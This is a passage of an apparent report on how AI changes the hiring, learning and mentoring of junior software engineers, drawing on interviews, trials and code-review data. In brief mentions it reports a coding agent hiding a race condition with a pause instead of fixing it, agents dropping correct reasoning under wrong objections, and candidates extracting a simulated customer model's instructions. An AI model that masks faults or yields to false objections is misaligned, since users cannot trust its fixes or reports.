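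**Allowing AI.** In 2025, the design software company Canva dropped its algorithms and data structures interview for many engineering jobs. Newton gives two main reasons in *Yes, You Can Use AI in Our Interviews. In fact, we insist*. Covert AI use was getting harder to police, and almost half of Canva's frontend and backend engineers used AI coding tools every day. Candidates now get a larger, vaguer task, such as building a control system for takeoffs and landings at a busy airport, and choose their own AI tools. Interviewers look at how they clarify the requirements, divide up the work and correct the AI's mistakes.

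Some of Canva's engineers feared that the company would replace a rigorous test with "vibe-coding sessions", in which people accept whatever the AI writes. In the pilot, the best candidates asked good questions and kept control of the design, while those with little AI experience often struggled. Newton attributes their difficulty to poor judgment about AI's suggestions, but they could also have struggled because the tools were unfamiliar. Newton also says the interviews predict performance well but gives no figures.

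Candidates can game the new interview in a different way. Canva has published what it looks for, so they can rehearse asking clarifying questions and finding fault with the code. The agents have also improved a great deal since 2025. A task that needed several rounds of correction then may need one prompt now, so interviewers will have to keep making the tasks harder. Newton expected the format to need changes within six months.

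Voss (2026) reports in *A proposal* that Meta replaced only one of its two coding rounds with an AI-assisted one. This is a sensible hedge, because the other round still tests whether a candidate understands code without help. That round works only if the interviewer can be sure the candidate has no hidden help, so it is safest in person. Voss adds that Google is trying out interviews on understanding existing code, which is closer to a junior's daily work now that agents write more code than people can read.

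**Dropping the coding interview.** Rieseberg, a hiring manager at Anthropic, stopped giving coding interviews in October 2026. In *Hunger beats tenure* (2026), Rieseberg writes that the interview used to be a weak but useful predictor and no longer works, because Claude is better at the exercises and the most effective people on the team do well regardless of their test results. The change applies only to Rieseberg's own teams, though many people took it for company policy.

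That argument is flawed because you can't learn much about the people a coding interview turned away by comparing those who passed it. A basketball coach whose players are all very tall might make the same mistake and conclude that height doesn't matter. The interview may well have lost its value, but the success of existing staff isn't good evidence that it has.

Rieseberg thinks the change favors juniors because years of knowledge about particular programming tools now matter less. Anthropic as a whole has moved the other way in its technical hiring. Voss is skeptical of "hunger" as a criterion because interviewers can't define it, it could become a polite word for youth, and candidates can easily fake it for an hour.

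Research on interviews supports some of that skepticism. Voss cites a 2022 study by Sackett and colleagues, which found that the correlation between interview ratings and later job performance was 0.42 for structured interviews, which ask every candidate the same questions, and 0.19 for unstructured ones. Squaring these figures shows that structured interviews predict about 18% of the differences in performance and unstructured ones about 4%. An employer who replaces a coding test with an unstructured conversation could therefore learn less about how well a candidate will do the job.

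**A simulated customer.** Voss, an experienced software developer, proposes giving every candidate two language models. One plays a customer with a problem, and the candidate uses the other to build a solution. The test is meant to show who can work out what the customer needs. Customers often ask for the wrong thing and leave out important constraints, so the candidate has to question the request and find what is missing. This suits juniors because it doesn't depend on years of coding. It also takes hours rather than months, which makes it practical for a small company.

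Candidates could share the customer's hidden requirements online, as they have long shared coding questions, or use a third model to suggest what to ask. They might also trick the simulated customer into revealing its instructions. An employer could change the details for each candidate, but that would make the interview less uniform, and uniformity was one of its strengths. The simulated customer may also happen to give one candidate a more helpful answer than it gives another. Voss presents the interview as the best idea so far but gives no results from trying it.

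### What is still costly to fake

Demirer and colleagues found in app marketplaces that AI makes it easy to produce an app but not to get people to use it. An applicant whose program has 500 regular users has therefore shown something a coding agent can't provide. An applicant could buy fake users, but an employer can ask what real users complained about and what changed as a result. But finding users also takes luck, time and a talent for marketing, which a good engineer may lack.

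Datadog, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, tells candidates to expect live questions about any work they do at home. A candidate who let an agent make every decision will have trouble explaining choices such as where the program stores its data. Candidates can use AI to prepare, and those who learn enough to answer unexpected follow-up questions have learned what the employer wanted them to know. Live questioning works best face to face, because in remote interviews a hidden tool can suggest answers.

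**Paid trials.** In a paid trial, the candidate works with the team for a few days, often a week. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that AI tools don't seem to have disrupted remote companies that hire this way. Paid trials are the closest existing practice to Vaccari's supervised trial, and they show how someone handles corrections, which a portfolio can't. At a salary of $100,000, a week costs about $1,900, so trying out five finalists for a week each costs nearly $10,000, not counting the senior engineers' time. Paid trials suit unemployed applicants better than those who would have to take a week off from a job.

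**Referrals and degrees.** An employee who recommends a friend still risks some of their own reputation, and a degree still takes years. Neither was ever a precise measure of programming ability, but AI has made alternatives such as portfolios easier to produce.

Explanations and trials both take up senior engineers' time, so employers can use them only on a shortlist, and AI has made shortlisting harder. On Freelancer.com, applications per job rose from 29 to 63 after ChatGPT's release, while the number that employers seriously considered rose only from 12 to 17. Employers who can't read every application need a quick way to sort them, such as by the name of a university or former employer.

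### Credentials and contacts

The direct evidence that employers turn to an applicant's past when written applications lose their value comes from freelancing. Vaccari notes that Cui, Dias and Ye found that employers on Freelancer.com gave more weight to work histories, which beginners lack.

The evidence for permanent jobs is weaker. Voss cites The Pragmatic Engineer's finding that a growing share of the new software graduates hired come from elite universities. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that, at firms that adopted AI, graduates of elite universities lost fewer junior jobs than graduates of mid-ranked universities. Neither finding shows that weaker portfolios were the reason, because employers with too many applicants would favor famous universities anyway. Degree requirements in job advertisements have hardly changed.

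Even if credentials are gaining weight in hiring, AI's effect on portfolios might not be the main cause. Before AI, a project was worth building only if it had a good chance of leading to a job. In the earlier example, a 40% chance would have made the project worth 80 hours of work instead of 200, and the strong programmer, who needed 100 hours, wouldn't have built it. A scarcity of junior jobs can therefore make portfolios a weaker way into the profession, with or without coding agents.

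Some large employers are using internships to get better evidence of ability instead of relying on credentials. Voss reports that the online shopping company Shopify increased its internships from about 100 a year to more than 1,000, and that Cloudflare, which provides internet infrastructure, set a goal of 1,111 interns for 2026. An internship is in effect a months-long paid trial that can reveal a good engineer from an unknown university. Voss points out that startups lack the money and staff to do the same. Universities say that smaller businesses now do more of the hiring, so many beginners will apply to the employers least able to give them a trial.

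## An experiment on learning to program with AI help

Junior engineers used to learn most of their work on the job by doing simple tasks, many of which AI can now finish for them. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized trial of the effect on learning. Programmers who had an AI assistant while using an unfamiliar tool understood the tool less well afterwards than programmers without one, and the assistant saved them little time.

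### The trial

Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers through a crowdworking platform and paid each $150. All had used Python for more than a year, wrote it at least weekly and had tried AI coding tools. None had used Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for asynchronous programming. Asynchronous programming lets a program do other work while it waits for something slow, such as a reply from a website.

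Anthropic described the participants as "mostly junior" in its summary of the trial, but 29 of the 52 had at least seven years of coding experience and only four had three years or less. Most had also used asyncio, Python's standard library for asynchronous programming, so they were mainly learning a new tool rather than new concepts.

Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio: a timer that prints a message every second while other code runs, and a program that fetches records and handles missing ones. All participants had written instructions and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write a complete solution on request. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as possible. Afterwards, all 52 took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on finding bugs, reading code and the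 ideas behind Trio.

The AI group scored about 50% on the quiz. The other group scored 4.15 points higher out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points, although Shen and Tamkin give it as 17%. If AI had no effect, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in a hundred. Because the trial was small, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 7 points, so the evidence that AI reduced learning is stronger than the evidence for how much it did.

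The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second program, while everyone with AI finished, so a longer time limit would probably have widened the gap. Some AI users spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The largest difference in scores was on debugging and the smallest was on reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, but screen recordings suggest an explanation. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical AI user. Some errors came from misunderstanding Trio, such as leaving out the keyword `await`, without which Python never runs the function. People who had to fix that mistake themselves had practiced what the quiz tested.

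In a 20-person pilot, people without AI wasted a lot of time on ordinary Python details, such as how to format text, and the AI group was much faster. In the main trial, Shen and Tamkin gave everyone hints about those details, and most of the difference in speed disappeared.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted the AI users by what they asked for:

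| What they did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Handed over the whole task | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
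| Had the AI repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI, and were no slower than the 12 in the bottom three, who averaged 33%. So it looks possible to use an assistant without learning less, but there is little sign that anyone learned more than they would have without one.

These comparisons are not randomized, because participants chose how to use the assistant. Someone who already understood asynchronous programming might need only a few questions about concepts and would have done well on the quiz anyway, while someone who was struggling had more reason to keep asking the AI to fix things. The groups are also tiny, and Shen and Tamkin sorted the patterns into good and bad by their quiz scores, which tends to exaggerate the difference.

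People who retyped the AI's code took longer than people who pasted it, but scored about the same.

### Limits of the trial

The trial lasted about an hour and the quiz came straight after the coding, so the trial can't show whether the gap would last or whether the AI users would have caught up the next time they used Trio. Participants earned the same fee however much they learned, and none needed Trio for their jobs, so they had less reason to understand the code than a junior who will have to maintain it.

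Shen did the research in a fellowship program at Anthropic, and Tamkin works there. Anthropic sells coding agents, so the main result was unwelcome to the company. The researchers also registered their plan before the trial and published their notes on the recordings. The evidence is weaker for the finding that suits Anthropic better, which is that people can use AI and still learn if they use it well.

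The assistant was a chatbot, whereas many engineers now use agents. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to harm learning more, because they require even less of the user.

### Later experiments with student programmers

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game based on tic-tac-toe. Some had a coding agent that edited their files directly. The rest had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Each student then answered 12 questions about their own program, such as what a piece of code was for and how the game would behave if it changed.

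The agent users built a more accurate game in less time, but they scored much lower on the questions, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. Everyone then had 20 minutes to add features to their own game with only the chatbot. The agent users started with better code that they understood less well, and they did only slightly better than the others.

That last task takes the agent away, which few employers would do, so its result may overstate the practical harm. The comprehension result matters more for work, because an engineer who doesn't understand a program can't judge what an agent has done to it. The experiment had no group without AI, and it measured understanding of one program, a narrower thing than skill that carries over to other programs.

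Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, came closer to repeating the original trial, with real beginners. They gave 55 computing students in Sydney three C programming exercises to do with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the code and the search group 69%. On ten questions about the work, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the search group 53%. Two days later the gap was almost the same, at 39% and 52%. By then 12 of the 29 ChatGPT users could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with one of the 26 search users.

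The ChatGPT group also spent a third less time on the exercises, about 16 minutes instead of 24, so part of the gap may come from less practice. Bergh and Vassar also cite an early experiment with a different result, in which AI improved the code of novices learning Python without significantly changing what they remembered, either immediately or a week later.

The longer-term evidence comes from observing how people choose to use AI. In *Patterns of Learner–AI Interaction and Academic Performance in an Object-Oriented Programming Course*, Lepp (2026) found five styles of AI use among students in a university course in Estonia, including heavy use for concepts and debugging but little for writing code. Students with different styles differed in how hard they found the assignments, but their assessment results did not differ significantly. On a competitive programming site, Yao (2026) found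 that signs of reliance on AI during practice predicted smaller gains in skill among people who used it to replace their own work, but not among those who used it to complement that work. Fan (2026), who summarizes Yao's study in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, warns that such patterns can't separate the effect of AI from the kind of person who uses it that way.

### Where AI has helped people learn

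The best-known workplace evidence comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied an AI assistant for support staff. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review, reports that the study covered 5,179 workers. According to Shen and Tamkin's summary, the assistant raised the number of problems that staff resolved by 15% on average. Newer and less skilled workers gained most.

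Higher output with the tool is not evidence of learning, because the gain might disappear without the tool. But *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes the study as suggesting that inexperienced staff retained what they had learned. Support work may suit this kind of learning, since similar problems come up many times a day and workers soon see from the customer's reaction whether an answer was right. A junior engineer, by contrast, may not see the consequences of a poor design for months.

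*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey practiced math with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a tutor version of it, or no AI. The tutor used material from teachers to give hints instead of answers. During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than those without AI, and students with the tutor did 127% better.

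On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI. Students who had used the tutor scored about the same as those without AI. The tutor therefore avoided most of the harm, but the much higher practice scores of students who used it did not lead to better exam results. Practice scores were a poor measure of learning with either tool.

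Contractor and Reyes (2026) found a more favorable result in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who were free to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI, and 3.9 points higher on a second test a week later. Some of the immediate gain may come from cheating. More of the AI group admitted breaking the rules on the first test, and excluding the students who admitted it nearly halves the effect. Nobody broke the rules on the second test, but the gain was only marginally significant.

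### What decides the direction

Fan argues that people learn by recalling, guessing, checking and correcting, so AI reduces learning when it takes over these steps. It can help when it leaves those steps to the learner and makes explanations easier to find. In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, most AI users asked for explanations, and they kept most of their gains. The few who had AI write their essays submitted much better ones than other students, but they had no advantage when they wrote alone a week later.

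There is fairly good evidence that this can be changed on purpose. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered randomly chosen learners toward doing more of the thinking while using the same AI tool, and four of them raised later test scores. In one of the other two, written advice led learners to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but did not improve their exam results. Fan points out that researchers can randomize the tool or the instructions but not how hard a person thinks, so it is likely but not proved that the extra thinking raised the scores.

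How much time people spend on a task also matters. Most of Contractor and Reyes' students used their full 35 minutes. Those with AI spent about as long as those without, so they put the time they saved on writing into reading and searching. Shen and Tamkin asked people to hurry, and Bergh and Vassar's students could stop when they had finished. Workplaces are usually closer to these last two studies, because a junior who finishes a task in half the time with AI gets another task.

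Learners' prior knowledge may also matter. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Autor and colleagues (2026), in which practice with an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Unlike experts, beginners have no version of their own to compare with the AI's draft, which is a reason for junior engineers to write some code before they see the AI's version.

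### A junior's first year

None of these researchers followed a junior engineer through a year of paid work, so any advice is inferred from much shorter sessions. The most useful tasks to do without AI are probably the first few in an unfamiliar library or part of the product, especially bug fixes. Juniors will need to find faults in code that agents write, and debugging is the skill that suffered most in Shen and Tamkin's trial. Juniors should at least read the error and guess its cause before asking an AI.

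Being stuck for a whole afternoon teaches little. Bergh and Vassar's researchers stepped in when a student had made no progress for ten minutes, and clarified the task or suggested a direction without giving any code. A mentor could use a similar rule, or tell an AI assistant to follow it. The hints need to be specific. In a trial with 329 students that Fan describes, those who got only questions to reflect on were much less likely to revise their work than those told what to fix.

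AI can safely do tasks that the junior has already done several times, and details such as text formatting that cost time without teaching much. It is also useful for explaining old code. When an agent writes something new to the junior, the experiments point to some sensible habits:

- Describe the change in technical terms instead of pasting in the ticket.
- Ask for short, simple code, and accept the changes one file at a time.
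- Keep asking questions until the code makes sense.

In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students tended to understand their programs better when they wrote prompts in technical terms, had shorter code or accepted changes file by file. Those who checked each file also knew more to begin with, but they still understood less than the average student who had written the code, so reviewing code carefully doesn't replace writing some of it. The evidence for asking the AI questions is mixed. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the two people who asked questions until they understood the code had the best quiz scores. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the six students who asked the agent for explanations had slightly lower comprehension scores, on average, than users of any other kind of prompt.

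These habits take extra time, and the difference grows as agents improve. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, people who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than people who gave the AI the whole task. When an agent can finish a day's work alone, the difference is hours, so a manager can't expect juniors to do everything the slow way. It makes more sense to choose a few tasks for learning and give them realistic deadlines.

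Banning AI for those tasks won't be enough. In Shen and Tamkin's early pilots, between a quarter and a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. Mentors also have to ask juniors about their code, because they can't judge understanding from the finished code alone. Novices with an agent submitted games as accurate as those of experienced students.

A mentor can reuse questions from the experiments, such as asking the junior, with the code out of sight, what a function is for and what would happen if a certain condition were missing. The mentor can also plant a bug for the junior to find, or ask for a small extra feature built without an agent. These checks can come right after the task, because the gap in Bergh and Vassar's experiment was as large then as it was two days later.

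Juniors may also be able to say where they need help. In Balepur and colleagues' study, students who used an agent rated their own understanding lower than students who used a chatbot rated theirs, and students' ratings broadly matched their scores. A mentor short of time could start by asking which part of a code change the junior would least like to explain.

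## Mentoring by senior engineers: one company's records and Microsoft's proposal

Mentoring juniors takes time that senior engineers could spend writing code. Companies rarely know how much, because mentoring happens in the middle of other work, but the written comments from code review provide a partial record. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023), in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, used those comments to study software engineers at a large American online retailer. When a whole team sat together, juniors got more feedback and wrote better code, while senior engineers wrote less code. The paper's June 2026 revision follows the company from 2019 to 2024.

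### Teaching through code review

Two colleagues usually reviewed each program, the economists' term for one submitted change. One was from the author's team and the other knew the part of the code being changed. In 70% of reviews, the reviewer had been at the company longer than the author. Managers asked senior reviewers to explain the reasons for their suggestions, but the company did not reward commenting at length, because people could easily have earned the reward with trivial remarks.

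The economists used the office closures of 2020 to measure the effect of sitting together. Before the closures, 49% of engineers on the headquarters campus belonged to teams that shared one building, and 34% to teams split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. Which kind of team an engineer joined often depended on whether there was a free desk near the others. When the offices closed, engineers on one-building teams lost much more contact with nearby colleagues than those on split teams did. The comparison covers 1,055 engineers and 174,014 comments between August 2019 and December 2020.

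While the offices were open, engineers on one-building teams received 1.92 (23.9%) more comments per program than engineers on split teams. After the offices closed, the gap shrank to 0.57 comments. Following the same engineers over time, the economists estimate that losing nearby teammates cut feedback by 18.3%. Comments from reviewers on other teams did not change in this way, so differences in the teams' work probably do not explain the gap.

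Women lost the most feedback, about 3.7 comments per program, and younger engineers lost about 2.5. Engineers who were neither young nor new to the company had no detectable loss. The comments that disappeared were also better than average. Outside engineers rated a sample of 5,377 comments, and based on a model trained on their ratings, the number of useful, well-explained comments fell by an estimated 21 to 23%.

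Engineers who sat with their teams asked 48% more follow-up questions in their reviews, and about half of the extra feedback came through these exchanges. When one member of a team worked in another building, colleagues who still sat together exchanged 14.5% less feedback, probably because the team had moved its daily meeting online.

### What the teaching cost

| Measure | Period | Teams in one place compared with other teams |
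|---|---|---|
| Comments received per program | Offices open, 2019–2020 | 1.92 more |
| Programs by senior engineers | Offices open, 2019–2020 | 0.76 fewer a month |
| Programs by junior engineers | Offices open, 2019–2020 | About the same |
| Programs with a serious bug | Three office days a week, from 2023 | 1.4 percentage points lower |
| Engineers leaving for better jobs | Offices closed | 1.2% a month, against 0.9% |
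| Total pay | Before and after the closures | About the same |

The loss of 0.76 programs a month is large, since the average engineer wrote about two a month in the company's main body of code. The difference disappeared once the offices closed and came back when the company asked people to return three days a week. Engineers aged 29 or over whose teammates were based in the same city then wrote 1.4 fewer programs a month than engineers of that age on scattered teams, counting all the company's code rather than only the main body. The average engineer in the early data was 29 and had been at the company for 1.4 years, so these "experienced" engineers were not veterans.

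Juniors' code improved in return. Under the three-day rule, engineers on same-city teams were 2.2 percentage points less likely to add files that someone later deleted. Such deletions, a sign of wasted or badly made work, appear in about 15% of programs. These engineers were also less likely to introduce a bug serious enough for the company to undo the change at once. Both gains were roughly twice as large for new and young engineers. Some of the benefit lasted into the closures, when everyone received similar amounts of feedback but engineers who had previously sat with their teams were 3.1 percentage points less likely to introduce such bugs.

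The quality gain did not immediately make up for the lost output. If engineers on scattered teams write 100 programs and 15 contain files that someone later deletes, 85 programs last. Engineers on same-city teams wrote about 12% fewer programs, so they would write 88, of which about 11 would contain such files and 77 would last. The company benefits overall only if the juniors stay long enough for their later work to make up the difference.

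By the end of the closures, almost a quarter of the engineers from one-building teams had left for better jobs, compared with a sixth of those from split teams. There was no similar gap in layoffs, dismissals or other resignations. The company based pay on how people performed relative to their teammates, so an engineer whose whole team had learned a lot earned no more for it, and other employers could offer more. Emanuel and colleagues reported in their 2023 abstract that sitting together held back pay raises at first and increased them later. Their 2026 revision finds similar total pay for the two groups, so the earlier result is not a reliable guide to how mentoring affects a career.

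Over half of the engineers the company hired while its offices were open were also under 29, compared with less than a third during the closures. The economists think companies prefer to hire experienced people when they can't easily train new ones. Using national data, they estimate that the spread of remote work explains 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024, and the pattern holds after they adjust for occupations' exposure to AI. They advise caution about this estimate, which depends on comparing occupations that differ in many ways. It is still a reason to doubt that AI caused all of the decline in junior hiring.

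The study measures where people sat, which affects more than teaching. Some of the seniors' lost output may have gone into office conversation that taught nobody anything. But spoken advice leaves no record, so the comments probably understate how much teaching took place. The trade-off was also measured before coding agents, with data on comments ending in 2020 and data on output and quality ending in mid-2024. Juniors then still wrote most of their own code, and seniors had no agent to give small tasks to.

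### More code than people can review

Agents have increased the amount of code waiting for review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling the pull requests each engineer completed. By April 2026, the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The total number of pull requests had roughly tripled, as the number of developers also grew, but the number of reviewers had grown only by half.

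The company coped by giving much of the reviewing to AI. The share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%, and the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. The company's later reversals of changes did not become more common, but they are a crude measure of quality and don't show what the engineers who wrote the code learned.

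The number of pull requests with a written human comment didn't fall for the average developer. It was about eight a month at the earlier rates (39% of 21.2) and about nine at the later ones (21% of 44.3). If those averages hold for juniors, they got about as much written feedback each month as before, spread over twice as many pull requests. By then the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI, so a comment was also more likely to concern a decision the junior hadn't made. Participants in Shen and Tamkin's learning trial understood less when AI did the work, and a reviewer's comment may do little to help a junior who doesn't understand the code.

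He and colleagues do not report comments separately for junior and senior authors, so the juniors' share may have changed in either direction. Reviewing AI-written code also seems to take longer. In their data, it took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval than other code by the same author. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. He and colleagues found no such increase at their company.

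Newman, Bird and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). Of the 322 who answered questions about how code review had changed, 50% agreed that it had become less valuable for learning new coding approaches and 28% disagreed. The typical survey respondent had ten years' experience, so this is mostly evidence about what experienced developers learn from each other.

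In the same survey, 71% said their reviews now dealt more with matters such as design and intent. That could help juniors, who can get their syntax corrected by a machine but still need to hear why a design will cause trouble later. It helps only if seniors have time to write explanations. The typical respondent already spent six to ten hours a week on reviews, and those who used AI to review did not find it easier to keep up with them.

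*The End of Code Review* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that an agent can explain a change on demand and in more detail than a busy senior's rushed comment. This is plausible for explaining what code does. The paper acknowledges that teams would lose informal conversations that pass on unwritten knowledge, and recommends pair programming and structured mentoring to replace them.

### Small tasks and small questions

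A senior engineer with a coding agent may not need to give a junior anything to review. For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed six senior engineers and eight students or recent graduates in South Korea in March 2026. The seniors said they now did much of the routine work themselves with AI. A startup founder who had let many junior engineers go in late 2025 said this had made no difference to productivity, and asked what a junior could do better than "a 100,000-won Claude subscription".

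At one large company, juniors were still doing and learning much the same things, with AI added, even though a senior there could now do most of their work himself. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programs protect juniors' work at large companies. One exception among six participants, recruited through the researchers' own contacts, can't establish that. The explanation does fit the difference between Anthropic and IBM, where each employer decided what work to give beginners.

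For *From Junior to Senior*, Feng, Yun and Wang (2026) interviewed ten American engineers in their first year of full-time work and ten senior ones. Juniors tended to ask AI basic questions first, partly because seniors were busy. One junior's mentor said that ChatGPT could answer any further questions. Juniors still asked people why a colleague had made a particular decision, since only that colleague might know.

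Senior engineers don't necessarily miss being asked simple questions. One told Feng and colleagues that an earlier employer had criticized him for bothering senior engineers too much, and that AI had since replaced much of that. But simple questions used to lead to better ones, and a junior who takes the first question to a chatbot may never ask a person the follow-up. At the online retailer, follow-up questions accounted for half of the extra feedback.

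It is less certain how much mentoring has actually declined:

- In LeadDev's *The AI Impact Report 2025* (2025), based on 883 responses from an engineering community, 38% agreed that AI had reduced the direct mentoring juniors get from seniors. This is an opinion, and about a third of those who answered were managers of engineers.
- Some engineers at Anthropic reported fewer chances to mentor because colleagues now take their questions to Claude first. One said that junior people "don't come to me with questions as often".
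- Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, asked 248 office workers to imagine doing various tasks with or without AI. They were less inclined to ask a colleague for help after the scenarios with AI, especially in brainstorming. The experiment assigned the scenarios systematically, so it is better evidence of cause than the surveys, but it measured what people expected to do and was not limited to engineers.
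- *When AI Joins the Team!* (2026) reports the opposite association. Among 152 people in software teams, greater adoption of AI went with more interaction between colleagues, although some individuals said they now asked for help less.

The last result could mean that AI gives teams more to talk about, or that teams that already talk a lot adopt AI more readily. There is fairly good evidence that people ask colleagues fewer simple questions, but only weak evidence that they talk less overall. Some teams are deliberately replacing the lost contact. Fortune (2026) reports that the team behind Claude Code introduced pair-programming lunches because working with agents had become lonely. The team's manager said she learned something every time she watched colleagues work.

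### The preceptor proposal

Two Microsoft executives want companies to organize this contact and make it part of the job. Mark Russinovich, the technology chief of Microsoft's cloud business, and Scott Hanselman, a vice president, wrote the ACM essay that describes the old bargain between firms and beginners. InfoQ's *Russinovich and Hanselman Warn AI Is Hollowing out the Junior Developer Pipeline* (2026) describes the essay as a peer-reviewed opinion piece. Russinovich and Hanselman argue that agents multiply senior engineers' output but slow beginners down, because beginners can't tell when an agent is wrong.

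Their best example is a program that crashed because of a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first. The agent added a short pause to the code. This might keep the crash from appearing in tests without fixing the fault, so a beginner could easily accept it. When an engineer objected, the agent admitted that its reasoning was flawed. A beginner can't rely on such an admission, because agents also abandon correct reasoning when a user wrongly objects.

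Microsoft's proposed remedy is a preceptorship, an idea borrowed from nursing, in which an experienced practitioner supervises a learner during real work. Each preceptor would take three to five juniors for at least a year, with the numbers depending on the difficulty of the software and the juniors' experience. The proposal describes a traditional arrangement in which a technical lead might have ten juniors, hired to add capacity. In a preceptorship, the company accepts that juniors will reduce capacity at first and hires them to become the next senior engineers.

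Juniors would prompt the agent, find faults and review code with their preceptor, and would have to work out why the agent's output fails. The preceptor, one of a trained group of senior engineers, would explain judgments that experienced people usually make without comment. Russinovich and Hanselman also want coding assistants to have a beginner mode that asks questions before writing code, quizzes the learner and tracks weak points. The preceptor could read the junior's conversations with the assistant to see where help is needed.

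The essay is much vaguer about what preceptors get in return. It calls for companies to make juniors' growth an explicit goal and describes mentoring as a professional responsibility, but it doesn't propose extra pay, promotion credit or a reduction in other work, which is a serious gap. The company that He and colleagues studied officially measured progress by the number of completed pull requests per engineer, so a senior who spent a day a week teaching would have looked less productive. Rewarding preceptors for the number of comments they write would encourage the padding that the online retailer wanted to avoid. A company could instead reduce preceptors' other work and judge the results by what the juniors can do a year later.

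### Whether it would work

The essay reports no trial, and no company appears to have published results from one. Researchers have tested parts of the idea. Feng and colleagues gave five senior engineers the anonymous records of juniors' work with an AI agent on a debugging task. The seniors could see specific habits to correct, such as one junior's habit of sending new prompts without reading the answers. They advised juniors to start by asking the agent to explain the code and to make small, testable changes. The researchers did not check whether the juniors improved. An assistant that asks questions first would resemble the tutor in the Turkish mathematics experiment, which avoided most of the harm but did not raise exam results.

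A hypothetical company of 1,000 engineers loses 100 a year and replaces them all with juniors. With one preceptor for every four juniors, it needs 25 preceptors. If teaching takes half their week, the company gives up the work of 12.5 full-time senior engineers, just over 1% of its staff. At $250,000 a year per senior engineer, that time costs about $3.1 million, compared with $10 million for the juniors' salaries at $100,000 each.

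Russinovich and Hanselman say that experienced developers can finish complex tasks several times faster with agents. If they are right, and a senior's time is now worth three times as much to the company, the 12.5 engineers' work is worth about $9.4 million, nearly as much as the juniors' pay. The more productive agents make seniors, the more output a company loses when seniors leave that work to teach. The online retailer's seniors lost output to teaching when they had no agents, and the same hours of teaching would probably mean a larger loss now.

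Reading four juniors' conversations with an AI assistant adds to a preceptor's work when reviewers are already behind. Companies could limit this by asking juniors to pick out the exchanges that confused them. Juniors might also become more cautious if preceptors read everything, since part of a chatbot's appeal is that nobody else sees the question. In Chow and colleagues' experiment, though, people were more willing to ask colleagues for help when their AI use was visible to the team, which favors some sharing.

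If a quarter of the 100 juniors leave for better jobs once they are trained, the first-year cost per remaining junior rises from about $131,000 to $175,000, assuming the juniors produce nothing useful that year. Other employers then benefit from training they didn't pay for, which is a standard reason for firms to train too little. LeadDev suggests that companies should see mentoring as a way to keep people. At the retailer, engineers who had received more feedback left more often, which suggests that teaching alone won't keep them. However, the retailer didn't raise their pay as they improved, and a company that did might keep more of them but earn a smaller return on their training.

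Others doubt that juniors are such a burden. Willison (2026) quotes an account of an industry retreat which concluded that AI gets juniors through their unproductive early phase faster, and that they are more profitable than ever. Data from He et al. give this some support. Adopting AI raised output by 27% for engineers below senior level and by 42% for senior engineers, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. But output was counted in pull requests, which leaves out the time reviewers spend correcting them. If seniors have to repair what juniors submit, the juniors' higher output takes up some of the seniors' time.

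A company could test whether preceptors help fairly cheaply. It could randomly assign half of its new juniors to preceptors and the rest to its usual arrangements, then compare the groups after a year or two using the retailer's measures: serious bugs, files soon deleted, the seniors' own output and resignations. It would also need to test the juniors without AI, because an agent could make the two groups' finished code look the same.

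## Who pays to train juniors: three economic models

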